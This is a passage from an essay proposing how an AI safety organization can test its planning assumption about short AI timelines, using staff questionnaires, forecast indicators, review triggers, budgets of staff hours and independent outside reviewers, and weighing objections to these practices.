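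Everyone answers the questionnaire in January, April, July and October. The January answers are the baseline for the written case, the April answers show its immediate effect, and the July answers show how much of the effect has lasted. The July answers are also the baseline for the planning exercise.

| Task | People × hours | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 30 × 2 | 60 |
| Choosing indicators | 4 × 10 | 40 |
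| Forecasting for the log | 10 × 8 | 80 |
| Keeping records and scoring | 1 × 100 | 100 |
| Writing the case | 2 × 80 | 160 |
| Replying to it | 2 × 20 | 40 |
| Reading the case and reply | 30 × 2 | 60 |
| Writing the alternative plan | 6 × 30 | 180 |
| Comparing the plans | 30 × 4 | 120 |
| Year-end review | 5 × 8 | 40 |
| Total | | 880 |

These figures are guesses, but 880 hours is about half of one person's working year, or 1.7% of the organization's time. The outsider might need another week. An organization that can spare only 100 hours could keep the questionnaires and the ten indicators, and have an outsider read the results.

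For the November comparison, the organization can use an existing panel, such as the one described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which has run in waves since June 2025.

Three events should trigger a review:

- Over a year, the odds given by staff who answered both times rise or fall by a factor of more than 1.5 relative to the panel's. If the panel stays still, this means going from 20% to above 27% or below 14%.
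- Four or fewer of the ten indicators happen when the planning scenario gave each a 70% chance. If they are independent, this has about a 5% chance of happening under the planning scenario and a 63% chance under a rival that gave each 40%.
- The outside judge finds that the planners left a main argument unanswered.

The director then has 30 days to reply in writing, naming the evidence and saying how much it should change the staff's estimate. A review doesn't have to change the plan. If the director doesn't reply, the recorder puts the question on the board's agenda, so that a warning can't go unanswered, as the notes from the Israeli devil's advocate apparently did.

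### What the practices catch together

Suppose five of the ten indicators happen by November. Starting from 20%, that evidence alone should bring the staff down to about 11%, but in the October questionnaire they said 30%. Finding this gap takes both records, because the log doesn't include what people now believe about 2031, and the questionnaire shows that the same people changed their minds but not what they should have concluded from the year's events. To justify 30%, the staff need other evidence favouring their scenario by more than three to one.

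They should produce that evidence in the written exchange. The alternative plan helps show how much depends on the answer. At a credence of 30%, with stakes still six times as high, the short scenario's share of the effort would rise from 60% to 72%, a shift of nearly four of the 30 staff. If most of their projects would be just as useful with later timelines, the dispute matters less than it appears from the percentages.

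All four practices can fail for the same reason. People who agree about AI might choose indicators that can't count against their scenario, recruit a panel of friends, write a weak opposing case and praise the reply to it. Suppose each practice would catch a scenario that has become a belief half the time. If the practices worked independently, all four would miss it only 6% of the time (0.5⁴). But if there is also a 30% chance that everyone involved shares the belief too completely for any practice to catch it, all four would miss it 34% of the time, and adding a fifth check with the same people would hardly lower that figure.

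Funders can make staff less candid. Staff who think a grant depends on short timelines have a reason to hide their doubts, even in a private questionnaire. A funder who wants honest answers should say in advance that lower credence in short timelines won't end the grant, and should ask to see the replies to reviews rather than individual staff members' probability estimates.

### The case for concentrating on one scenario

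Some people in AI safety would object that these practices distract from the scenario where work matters most, in which AI arrives soon. The companies, technology and officials would then be much like today's, so a team can design its work around them. Concrete deadlines also help people think, since a team that asks what it must finish by next summer will notice a missing tool sooner than one preparing for "the coming decades". Work aimed at an early arrival often stays useful if AI comes later, but a ten-year project is no help if AI arrives in three years.

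This is a strong case, particularly for people who think there is an even chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. But some valuable projects are slow, and in his essay for Forethought, Ord lists founding research fields, building organizations, writing books and training students. He once thought it was too late for him to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have much effect. He now thinks that was a mistake, since a book with a 1-in-5 chance of being too late keeps most of its expected value.

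An organization can't tell from its own plan whether the field as a whole is neglecting slow projects. Even if everyone's credences are right, slow projects will get no funding if every funder backs only its top few choices and all those choices assume that advanced AI will arrive early. People disagree about whether the field already leans too far that way. Some think it leans too far toward late arrival, because much research on problems other than alignment assumes there will be time to use the results. An organization should therefore look at what others are doing before it decides how much to concentrate on its own top choices.

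None of these reasons for concentrating on short timelines requires a team to consider them more likely. A team can put 90% of its effort into short timelines and still record a 20% probability for them. The organization can also use the yearly planning exercise to test whether short-timeline work transfers well, by counting how many current projects staff would keep if they knew AI was coming in the 2040s. Constant questioning could still sap a team's drive, which is a good reason to limit it to four fixed dates.

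### Other objections

A correct rise in credence can also trigger a review. If staff went from 20% to 40% after METR's November report and the panel's estimate did not change, that would trigger one, yet the staff might well be right, since superforecasters have underestimated AI progress before. In that case the review would take the director a few days and leave a record of why the staff changed their estimate.

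Small teams can't score enough forecasts to learn much about their calibration. But five similar organizations that wrote different questions and pooled their results could collect 40 forecasts made at 90% confidence in about 16 months, while one organization alone would take almost seven years. The pooled results would measure the group's calibration, not any one team's, but they could reveal overconfidence that all five share and none would notice alone. The scenario test can work with fewer questions because it compares two explicit sets of predictions.

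Staff could also come to treat the checks as a formality. They might copy last quarter's number, give "general progress" as their reason, and skim the opposing case. The unanswered question in Anthropic's 16-person survey shows how easily people can miss a gap in a completed exercise. The recorder can watch for identical answers, vague reasons and late replies. If these become common, the organization would do better to drop half the practices and do the rest properly. If the director reads everything carefully and ignores it, the only good remedy is a board that is willing to object.

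### Bringing in outsiders

AI companies have recently given outsiders much more access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These arrangements grew out of work such as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot that examined the risk of misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

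When Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea of these evaluators in September, he described their job as verifying safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess whether models are aligned. That job doesn't include checking what the companies believe about timelines, so an evaluator could do it well while the company planned around a date that its evidence didn't support.

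Still, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes close. It estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which matters a great deal for timelines. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders can read METR's conclusions but can't check most of the reasoning. An AI safety charity has fewer commercial secrets, so it could let a reviewer publish nearly everything about its planning assumption.

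Finding independent reviewers is harder. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This seems too harsh on METR's work, since its review did find the problem with the 16-person survey. But the concern about social ties applies strongly to planning beliefs, because a reviewer from the same social circle may share the assumption without noticing it.

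Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. For a review of timelines, the reviewer's opinions matter at least as much as their finances. An organization that gives a scenario a 20% probability could pick one reviewer who gives it 5% and another who gives it 50%, record both estimates before showing them anything, and pay them regardless of what they conclude. If both say the evidence in the strategy is weaker than the staff believe, their conclusion is hard to dismiss as bias. Reviewers could also write the questionnaire, as a commenter on a Redwood Research post suggested for surveys of AI company staff.

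### Reconsidering short timelines in 2028

In mid-2025, one writer proposed that if the situation still felt basically the same in 2028, the whole AI safety community should pause and seriously reconsider its focus on doom. The writer compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level. The writer worried that disaster could seem imminent year after year, and that people might be responding to their own fear as much as to the evidence.

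Critics replied that many people with short timelines expected AGI between about 2032 and 2037, so little change by 2028 would be only weak evidence against them. Some thought 2032 or 2034 would be a better date, because growth in computing power will probably slow by around 2030. Others said people should update their views gradually as evidence comes in, rather than wait for a set date. The writer accepted at least part of this criticism. "Feels basically the same" is also too vague to score, and someone worried about capture shouldn't rely on feelings to judge the result.

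If transformative AI doesn't arrive in 2027, how far a person should lower their forecast depends on how they had spread their probability across the years. Someone who gave a 60% chance of arrival by the end of 2031, spread evenly over the five years from 2027, should fall to about 55%. Someone whose 60% included 50% for 2027 alone should fall to 20%. After the AI Futures Project's November revisions, more people may be close to the second position, which would make 2028 a better test now than when the writer proposed it. Staff can each write down today what they will believe on 1 January 2028 if transformative AI hasn't arrived, and the recorder can read their answers back to them then.
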